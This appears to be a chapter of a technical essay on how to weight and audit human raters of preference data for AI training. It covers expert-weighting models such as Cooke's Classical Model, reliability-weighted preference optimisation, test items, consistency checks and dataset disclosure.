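Dawid and Skene's model also treats all comparisons with the same true answer as equally hard. A later model called GLAD adds the difficulty of each item. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets it out, the chance that a rater with ability $\alpha$ is right about an item with easiness $\beta$ is

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\beta}}$$

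A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 60% of the time on one with an easiness of 0.2. A rater with an ability of 0.5 is right 62% and 52% of the time on the same two items.

GLAD describes difficult items better than unfamiliar ones. As long as easiness is positive, the more able rater is more likely to be right on every item. The formula therefore can't describe A becoming less accurate than B and C in a new field. Describing that requires a separate ability for each rater in each topic, such as 90% for A in algebra and 55% in topology. In 2010 Peter Welinder and colleagues published a similar model for image labelling that represented each annotator's skill along several dimensions.

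Topic-specific models still estimate the correct answers from the votes. If most raters in a topic share an error, such a model can classify them as specialists in that topic and the person who disagrees as a non-specialist. Splitting the data by topic also leaves fewer comparisons for estimating each rater's ability in each topic.

### Cooke's method for expert panels

Risk analysts deal with this problem by testing experts on questions whose answers the analysts already know. Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the Classical Model, in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, volcanic hazards and ice sheets. The test questions come from the experts' own field. One question was how many of 11,277 ground-beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016, and the answer was 200.

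Experts answer each question with three numbers. They should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges that should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

The calibration score measures how well the results fit those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula. If $s_k$ is the share of true answers in range $k$ and $p_k$ is the share that should be there, then for $N$ questions

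$$T = 2N\sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. If an expert answers ten questions and the four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, the score is 0.83. An overconfident expert whose ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.002.

Good calibration alone isn't enough, because an expert could achieve it with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score is therefore higher for narrower ranges. Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of an expert's 90% range.

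An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. In the example, the overconfident expert would get less than 1% of the total weight even with twice the information score. Experts with a calibration score below a cut-off get no weight. Analysts choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions, then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

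Performance weights can be very uneven. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions, and two surgical residents received 93% of the weight. Across the patients described, the panel's estimates of the chance of dying within 30 days ranged from 21% to 63% with equal weights and from 12% to 51% with performance weights. The residents may have judged risk better than the others, but 14 questions are not much evidence for such a large change.

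### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

A fair test must score the weights on questions that analysts didn't use to set them. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set weights from 80% of each study's test questions, scored the panel on the other 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights had the better score in 42.

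Across the 49 studies, performance weights did better than equal weights overall because they gave narrower, more informative ranges. They were less well calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 on the held-out questions, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The advantage of narrower ranges may not carry over to feedback raters, who choose between two answers and have no ranges to narrow.

Evidence on single best estimates is more relevant to raters. Colson and Cooke describe an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting 62 studies, so they are far from independent, but they give some support to weighting by performance.

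Researchers have argued about such tests since Clemen (2008) asked, in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, how the method performs out of sample and whether it rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly. Colson and Cooke report that performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies Clemen examined, a result that could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40.

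Both analyses removed one question at a time, and Cooke objects that this is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, so the panel gives heads a 50% chance. If we remove one tail, the first expert fits the remaining flips four times as well as the second and gets four times the weight. The panel then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head causes the same error in the other direction.

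The objection is sound, although it doesn't show how much of the disagreement it explains. Critics also doubt that test questions measure the expertise needed for the real ones. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), a reply to an evaluation by Bolger and Rowe, argues that the evaluation ignored extensive public data on experts' performance.

Those data do suggest that experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, swapping should have made no systematic difference. The real panels' average calibration score was above the median for the shuffled panels in 42 of the 49 studies. But in all these tests, the questions used to set the weights and those used to check them came from the same study. The results support using weights within a field, but they don't show that the same weights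 would work in another field.

Simulations by Calleo suggest that the cut-off may do more harm than good. With eight experts and 20 test questions, the optimised cut-off gave nearly all the weight to one or two people. Compared with equal weights, the panel's error on new questions was between 6% lower and 1% higher with the cut-off, and 14% to 19% lower without it. Dropping most of a panel loses the benefit of combining people who make different errors.

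*Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016), a large study for the World Health Organization, shows the risk of testing experts less carefully. The 72 experts worked remotely. Even on the questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in only 69% of 112 overlapping panels, compared with 97% of the 33 earlier studies. Experts who gave narrower ranges also tended to be less well calibrated, which is another reason not to use stated confidence as a weight.

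### Teachers with different specialties

Researchers have also tried to build differences in expertise into the reward model. An early statement of the problem came from Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*. They pointed out that standard methods treat all feedback as if it came from one person, although the reliability of a comparison depends on both the rater and the subject. They added a reliability term $\beta$ to the usual formula:

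$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two options differ in reward by 1, a teacher with $\beta = 2$ chooses the better one 88% of the time, and a teacher with $\beta = 0.2$ chooses it 55% of the time. Each of the four simulated teachers had a high $\beta$ for some comparisons and a low $\beta$ for others.

The teachers trained an AI system on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a figure walk. When the system asked a random teacher about each comparison, it earned an average reward of 396 on the first task and 259 on the second. When it always asked the most reliable teacher for that comparison, it earned 756 and 890. The result on the first task is less certain because rewards varied widely across the five runs.

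These gains are probably close to the best case, because the system had access to each teacher's true reliability, which a real team would have to estimate. Unreliable simulated teachers also just guessed, whereas real raters may rely on the same misleading cue and do worse than chance. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that the experiment needs repeating with real specialists and with language tasks.

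They also found that no teacher could reliably judge some comparisons, because the two options lay in different specialties. Choosing pairs with similar options raised the average reward slightly on the walking task, from 890 to 950, but lowered it on the pole task, from 756 to 580, perhaps because similar pairs are often uninformative. A follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023), also considers what each teacher costs, since a specialist's answer may be better but not worth the price.

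Some newer methods weight the training data. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from the ratings, uses it to weight their votes, and makes uncertain comparisons count less in training. This should reduce the effect of careless raters. But if the estimates come only from agreement, an error that raters share can look certain and keep its full influence, while a rater who correctly disagrees makes the comparison look uncertain.

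*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison its own weight $w$, the chance that the recorded choice matches the true preference. If the model being trained currently gives the recorded choice a probability $q$ of being truly better, the probability of seeing that record is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \left(w-\frac{1}{2}\right)(2q-1)$$

The record counts fully at $w = 1$, has no effect at $w = 0.5$, and counts as evidence for the other answer below 0.5. A team could set $w$ by rater and topic. For rater A, the multiplier $w - 0.5$ would be 0.40 in the familiar field and 0.05 in the new one, so A's ratings would have much less influence in the new field.

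A team can also choose weights to suit a particular use. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights mixed preference data to train specialised reward models, and reports that this works on real human preferences. For unfamiliar outputs, the team needs some trustworthy data from the new topic to fit the weights to. Otherwise, it would fit them to the same errors it wants to remove.

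### Pulling scores towards the average

Weighting raters by their test scores can make verdicts less accurate when the test is small. Suppose three raters are all right 65% of the time, but they score 9, 7 and 6 on ten test items. If the team treats those scores as the raters' true accuracy and weights them accordingly, the first rater outvotes the other two, and the verdict is right 65% of the time. With equal weights, it would be right 72% of the time.

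The usual remedy is to pull each rater's score towards the average for the group in that topic. The team acts as if every rater had already answered some extra test items at the average rate. With $a$ imaginary right answers and $b$ imaginary wrong ones, a rater who gets $k$ of $m$ real items right has the weight

$$w = \ln\frac{a+k}{b+m-k}$$

Berend and Kontorovich prove that this is the best rule if raters' errors are independent and their accuracies follow the pattern that $a$ and $b$ describe. The table assumes a group average of 65% and 20 imaginary items, so $a = 13$ and $b = 7$.

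| Real items right | Raw accuracy | Raw weight | Adjusted accuracy | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None taken | – | – | 65% | 0.62 |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | −0.41 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | Infinite | 72% | 0.94 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 2.20 | 73% | 1.01 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 2.20 | 83% | 1.58 |

The scores of 9, 7 and 6 now give weights of 1.01, 0.69 and 0.55, so the second and third raters together can outvote the first. A rater who got 45 out of 50 right keeps much more of the advantage of a 90% score than one who got 9 out of 10.

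The number of imaginary items should depend on how much raters' true accuracies differ. Twenty is about right if they typically vary by 10 percentage points around the average. If they vary by only 5 points, it should be about 90, so a short test should barely change the weights.

In simulations with panels of five, Berend and Kontorovich found that the adjusted rule did best when there were very few known answers per expert. In one setup, taking scores literally became the best approach after about 13 known answers. In another, taking scores literally needed about 60 known answers to beat even a cruder rule that weights each person by accuracy minus 50%, and the adjusted rule stayed ahead throughout.

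In the new field, the team should start Rater A at that field's group average, not at 90%. The team has to measure that average, since it may be much lower than in the old field. If 30 raters each answer the same five items, the team has 150 results, but one misleading item could still move the average a lot because there are only five items.

Even different items can overlap. In three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 test questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, because many asked about the same quantity in different regions or years. The exact figures depend on the model of the overlap. Similarly, twenty test items built around the same mistake would provide little information about a rater's skill at finding other mistakes.

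### When equal weights or no weight are safer

Equal weights are a good default when raters have similar records or have judged few test items on the topic. Economists who combine forecasts have often found that a simple average does as well as weights estimated from past performance, partly because the estimates add errors. A team can check whether unequal weights help by setting them on some of its test items and comparing the results with equal weights on the rest. Unequal weights are worth the extra complexity only if they produce clearly better verdicts.

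In the mathematical model of *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information* (2026), weighting helps most when the average person is close to guessing but a smaller group is well informed, and it adds little when average accuracy is already high. A few specialists may therefore deserve much more weight on unfamiliar topics, but those are also the topics where a team has the least evidence about who the specialists are. It makes sense to use test items on those topics first.

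If everyone who judged a comparison is wrong, no set of positive weights can produce the right answer. When a group's accuracy in a topic can't be distinguished from 50%, the team should leave those preferences out of training and send the comparisons to other raters or to a test. If the group's true accuracy is below 50%, giving its ratings equal weight would be worse than leaving them out, because pooling makes a shared error look more certain.

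In theory, a team could reverse the votes of a group that is right only 45% of the time. If that estimate is correct, reversal would give 55% accuracy, but if the true figure is 55%, reversal would make useful data misleading. The possible gain is small, and the estimate may depend on a handful of unusually deceptive items. I expect reversal to be worthwhile only when a large, varied test shows accuracy far below 50%, and in that case the team should probably fix the instructions or change the raters.

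### When raters want different things

All these methods assume that one answer is right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long. Suppose 70 raters always choose the shorter answer and 30 always choose the longer one. Dawid and Skene's method, starting from the majority verdict, would rate the 70 as perfectly accurate and the 30 as always wrong. It would then treat the shorter answer as certainly right and count the minority's votes as evidence for it.

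*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends giving less weight to people whose answers change with the wording or order of a question, while keeping differences between people who answer consistently. This requires repeating some comparisons, because one round isn't enough to tell whether a rater who disagrees with the others has different taste or no settled preference.

When the aim is to represent users, each group's total weight should match its share of users. If a group makes up half of the users but only a fifth of the raters, each of its members should count 2.5 times as much as in a simple average, and everyone else 0.625 times as much. Raters' scores on factual test items shouldn't affect these weights.

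Many comparisons need both kinds of weight. When comparing two answers about a medicine, the team can weight raters by their tested accuracy to decide which dose is correct, and by how well they represent patients to decide which explanation is kinder. This only works if raters answered the two questions separately.

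## How can an audit show that raters were beyond their competence?

An audit measures how accurate raters are on each topic, which a team needs to know to choose sensible weights. Raters are beyond their competence when they do little better than guessing on items that people who know the topic mostly get right.

### The steps of an audit

1. State what the data covers, by topic and type of output. "Mathematics" is too broad, because raters may judge short calculations well and long topology proofs badly.
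2. Draw a random sample from every combination. The creators of *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, checked 481 answers spread over all eight of its categories. They found errors in 8, or 1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 3.2%. A sample of suspicious-looking answers would contain more errors but couldn't show how common they are.
3. Measure accuracy and confidence on test items hidden among the ordinary work. In the fact-checking study by Huang and colleagues, test items made up a quarter of each specialist's batch.
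4. Give the same raters test items from a familiar topic, and give both sets to specialists in the new one.
5. Decide what to keep, using rules written before anyone sees the results.

### An example with 200 test items

Suppose raters judge 200 different test items from a new topic and get 122 right, or 61%. Their mean confidence is 85%, so they are overconfident by 24 points. The 95% interval for their accuracy is

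$$0.61 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{200}}$$

or about 54% to 68%. The raters are probably better than a coin, but not by much. With 50 items the interval would be about 27 points wide, from 47% to 74%, and the team couldn't tell whether its raters were guessing or fairly good.

The judgments need to be of different items. If ten raters judged the same 20 items, and their results on each item had a correlation of 0.2, the 200 judgments would be worth only about 71 independent ones, and the interval would be about 23 points wide.

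The team also tests the raters on 200 familiar items, and has specialists in the new topic judge both sets.

| | Familiar topic | New topic |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy | 82% | 61% |
| Raters' mean confidence | 88% | 85% |
| Raters' overconfidence | 6 points | 24 points |
| Specialists' accuracy | 70% | 86% |

The raters score 21 points lower on the new topic (interval about 12 to 30), but their confidence falls by only 3. The specialists score 86%, so people with the right knowledge can judge the new items. If the specialists had also scored about 61%, the items would be difficult for everyone, and hiring different raters probably wouldn't help.

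The 61% could still be an average of two very different results. Suppose half of the new items are short calculations, which the raters judge correctly 78% of the time, and half are long arguments, which they judge correctly 44% of the time. The team could keep the ratings of calculations and set aside the ratings of arguments until specialists have judged those arguments. With 100 items of each type, the interval for the arguments runs from 34% to 54%, so the team can't be sure that those ratings are worse than guesses, but it has no good reason to train on them. The team should decide in advance how to divide the items, because anyone who tries enough divisions will find a group with poor results by chance.

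### Making test items for a new field

A new field rarely has a ready set of known answers to check raters against. An audit team can instead wait for outcomes, ask specialists with deeper knowledge, plant errors in the material being rated, or use results that a machine can check.

Outcomes don't depend on a rater's opinion, but they may measure something other than what the raters were asked to judge. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses acceptances, prizes and votes as labels for creative work in 44 datasets. It lists what might distort each label, such as the length, period, venue or genre of the works. A story may win a prize partly because of where it was published. The audit team must also make sure that raters don't already know the outcome.

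Specialists can settle a question sooner, but their answers contain mistakes too. Huang and colleagues compared their AI fact-checker with the recorded answers to 188 scientific claims in an existing dataset. The fact-checker disagreed with 29 of the answers, and in 12 of those cases the evidence supplied with the answer didn't support it. Specialists who write test answers should therefore give their evidence, and a second specialist should check it without knowing the first one's verdict. Even so, a mistake that both specialists and raters learned will pass as correct.

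Planted errors are the easiest to produce in large numbers, because the team only has to confirm that its change made a correct text wrong. Huang and colleagues based theirs on mistakes AI systems had made, including misattributed sources, reversed causes and claims that dropped an important qualification. Planted errors still need checking. For *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can repair faulty laboratory instructions, five reviewers with doctorates examined a fifth of the test instances in each error category. They checked that each error had the stated type and location, that the correction worked, and that nothing else had changed.

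Without checks, many altered items may not test what they should. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of users' final messages to see whether AI models noticed the gap. Of 33 altered messages, 14 could still be answered, and 24 broke off in the middle of a word, which a rater could spot without knowing any medicine.

Raters can also identify the better answer from subtler clues, such as length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), legal experts compared answers that were deliberately made to differ in quality, such as excellent and good. Better legal answers may well be longer, because they cover more exceptions, so a rater who always picked the longer one might score well. A team can reduce this problem by including pairs in which the worse answer is longer.

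Raters' accuracy on an audit also depends on the share of planted errors. In Huang and colleagues' study, 84% of the test items were false, compared with 27% of the other claims. The specialists scored 60.8% on the test items. If they judged every sound item correctly, they caught only 53% of the planted errors, but with the same skill they would be right on about 87% of claims in a set where 27% were false. If they rejected many sound items, they would do much worse on that set. An audit should therefore report accuracy on sound and flawed items separately.

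Programs and proof checkers can give more dependable answers, as long as raters don't see the result before they choose. But these tools work only for outputs a machine can check. A rater who is good at finding code that crashes may be bad at judging whether a program is well designed.

The most serious weakness, which every method shares, is that items whose answers are easy to establish may also be easier to judge, so raters can look more competent than they are. None of the planted errors in *EduPanel*, for instance, required outside knowledge to spot, although those errors matter most in an audit of competence. A team can also make the opposite mistake by planting errors subtler than the real ones.

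To see how much unsettled comparisons could change the accuracy estimate, the team can draw a small random sample of real comparisons and try hard to settle all of them. Suppose specialists settle 45 out of 60, and the raters were right on 30 of those, or 67%. The raters' accuracy on the whole sample could then be anywhere from 50%, if they were wrong on all 15 unsettled items, to 75%, if they were right on all of them. Reporting that range is better than assuming the unsettled items resemble the others.

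### What agreement can and cannot show

Agreement is much cheaper to measure than accuracy, but very different raters can produce the same level of it.

| Raters comparing two answers | Two raters agree | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 90% of the time | 82% | 90% |
| Independent, each right 61% of the time | 52% | 61% |
| All follow a cue that is right 40% of the time | 100% | 40% |
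| Half always prefer the shorter answer, half the longer | 50% | No right answer |

Agreement is more informative when the team also has test results. Raters who are each right 61% of the time would agree on about 52% of comparisons if their errors were independent. If they agree on 80%, they must often make the same mistakes, so adding more of these raters will correct few of those mistakes.

Afrasyab's study shows that judges can agree with one another more than with outside experts. Four AI judges decided whether medical answers handled missing information appropriately. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.65 with one another but only 0.20 to 0.43 with a panel of three physicians. In a sample of 50 answers, the AI judges approved 66% to 84%, while two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%. The clinicians differed by 18 points, so there was no single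 expert standard to match.

Low agreement can come from guessing, vague instructions or differing standards, as with the psychiatrists who disagreed about how an AI system should describe its limits. The team can tell these causes apart by asking raters for their reasons and testing the raters' knowledge of the facts.

Sometimes a specialist has the wrong knowledge for the question. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, reports that academic and clinical experts often overestimate how well people with intellectual disabilities will understand a simplified text. The intended readers are better judges of how well they understand it.

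### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a comparison shows whether a rater has a settled judgment, even when nobody knows the right answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That many repeats is enough to detect a rater who answers almost at random, but not to rank raters. If a rater gives the same answer on 15 of 20 repeats, their true rate of consistency could plausibly be between 53% and 89%.

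Inconsistency limits how accurate a rater can be. If a rater gives the same answer on a share $c$ of repeats, where $c$ is at least one half, then for choices between two answers

$$\text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{c - 1/2}{2}}$$

A rater who makes the same choice on 68% of repeated comparisons can be right at most 80% of the time, assuming they don't deliberately change their answers. High consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because a rater who always follows the same bad cue is perfectly consistent. The team should also swap the order of the two answers when it repeats a comparison, or a rater who always clicks on the left one will also look consistent.

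Raters change their choices more often when the two options are close. In the three-day repeat test for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people kept 74% of their "much better" choices and 59% of their "slightly better" ones. The team should therefore compare raters on similar pairs, or it may penalise those who received the hardest ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues' best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters and took their majority verdict. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

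Those 17 prompts are 11% of the total. The two counts add up to 28, or about 18.7%, which is probably where the published figure comes from. If so, removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of the verdicts. Even that rate may be higher than it would be in ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline prompts.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question. It compared how much a person's ratings varied within one theme, such as child harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts, and didn't use repeat ratings. But Li and colleagues wrote prompts of different severity, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Someone who rated every prompt about children at 95 would look more consistent than someone who distinguished mild from severe cases.

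A separate comparison of reworded prompts gives clearer evidence of unstable judgments. For three pairs of prompts that made essentially the same request in different words, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and another version of it 0.

### Does filtering remove legitimate views?

In the PluriHarms data, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the other half, so keeping only that half makes the ratings stricter. Some of the people removed may simply have had a more permissive view. Li and colleagues found that raters with more experience of online abuse tended to see more harm, while more educated, male and liberal raters tended to see less. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so they matter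 less than the prompts do, but the differences aren't random.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency, so their filter is less likely to remove mainly one demographic group. Filters based on disagreement are riskier. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered some content unsafe that the overall majority had labelled safe. Removing raters for disagreeing with the majority would also remove some of the evidence of those views.

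In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested common filters for spammers, meaning careless or dishonest raters, on two datasets in which the original researchers had already identified them. The filters often removed honest raters who disagreed with others. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of raters, although 15% to 19% were spammers. When they removed more, the average rating moved away from the honest raters' average. Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer randomly.

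These results concern opinions about harmful language and working conditions. When a comparison has a right answer, the team has more reason to remove raters who fail a fair test. For questions of value, it is safer to remove raters only for clear signs of carelessness, such as failed attention checks, and to keep the original ratings so others can undo the removal.

### Warning signs that need no known answers

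Most comparisons in a batch have no known answer, so the team also needs signs it can look for across the whole batch. These signs mainly help the team decide where to use its test items, and none of them proves that a judgment is wrong.

One sign that raters are beyond their competence is that their choices follow length, formatting or a confident tone more closely than usual. Some preference for these traits is normal. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest link between length and preference, and length alone couldn't predict which answer people chose. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly three preference datasets favoured certain traits, with 0 meaning no preference either way. The scores were 0.06 to 0.10 for confident statements and 0.09 to 0.23 for structured formatting.

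The team should compare how often raters choose the longer answer on familiar and new topics. If the rate rises from 56% on familiar topics to 74% on a new one, raters may be relying on length because they can't follow the content. But longer answers may really be better on the new topic. Test items with a short correct answer can help check this.

Very short rating times are another sign, but only when they are too short for the rater to have read the text. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long answers. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators had to read two stories of about 500 words each and rate them on six qualities, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. Reading both stories in 108 seconds requires more than 550 words a minute, over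 twice a typical reading speed, and leaves no time for the ratings. A steady pace doesn't show that someone is reading, though it was part of the researchers' reason for keeping an unusually fast annotator's data.

Moderate differences in rating speed are weak evidence of whether raters were beyond their competence. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but annotators spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they didn't. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that rating time only weakly indicated how strongly people preferred an answer.

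Slow reading can even be a sign of trouble. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers so that people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than pairs who agreed (338 milliseconds per word versus 315), though they had read almost the same share of the words. People often skipped the ends of answers, especially answers they rejected, so some test items should have their error near the end.

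Fast guessers can also score above or below 50% if they favour one position. *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions* describes yes-no tests on which the accuracy of rapid guesses ranged from 38% to 62%, depending on the group and type of item. Putting the right answer first in half of the test items removes this effect.

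The last sign is that raters rarely say they can't judge, though the evidence for this is indirect. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), two annotators, one a specialist in code and mathematics, checked material from many fields. They marked some examples "unfamiliar" and said they couldn't rule out that revised answers had become worse. If raters moving to a new field decline to rate no more often than before, they may not be noticing what they don't know. But they may instead know the field well, or lose pay when they decline, so the team should check both.

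### When to repeat the audit

An audit measures how particular raters judged particular outputs, so the team should repeat the audit after adding a topic, changing the instructions, recruiting new raters or training a new version of the model. A new version needs its own audit because training can leave errors that raters are worse at finding.

A smaller check on each weekly delivery can catch gradual changes. In the tweet study, all three annotators increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, and they confused negative with neutral tweets most often in the late batches. These checks need fresh test items, because raters may start to recognise the old ones.

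The answers to test items also need rechecking. Huang and colleagues let AI systems challenge recorded verdicts, and plan a new expert review whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. The threshold is a matter of judgment, but setting one in advance stops many small corrections from adding up unnoticed.

### What datasets disclose now, and what they should

Developers disclose little about their human preference data. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Suppliers' standard contracts often forbid buyers from publishing the data, so a developer who wants to release it has to negotiate permission before signing.

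Some public datasets are more informative. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), which collects votes on pairs of AI answers, warns that some voters may not read both answers or may be swayed by length, tone or formatting. Li and colleagues published their raters' demographic and psychological traits, but none of these measures whether a rater knew enough chemistry, for example, to judge a dangerous-sounding chemistry question.

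Researchers often delete the ratings they reject, which prevents others from checking the filter. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only two were still available and included both several ratings per item and the responses of known spammers. Published descriptions can also be hard to interpret. For *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), people recorded how the datasets in papers were produced. When the researchers rechecked 100 of these records, they found that 26% were wrong despite earlier quality checks, often because someone had mistaken human annotations for a model's.

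A dataset that includes unfamiliar outputs should give users enough detail to repeat the audit.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Topic, type, model version and date |
| Raters | A code for each person, how they qualified for the topic, and their test score with the number of items |
| Judgments | Each person's choice, confidence, time taken and any AI help, including comparisons they declined |
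| Test items | Where the answers came from, how many were planted errors, and accuracy on each topic with its interval |
| Filtering | The rules, how many people and ratings they removed, and the original data |

Such detailed records could identify raters, especially in a field with few specialists. De Langis and colleagues note this risk for mouse-tracking data. If a developer can't safely publish individual records, it can publish, for each topic, the number of raters, their accuracy and how often they declined. A user could then see that the raters in the example were right on only 61% of the new topic's test items, and decide whether to train on their other judgments.
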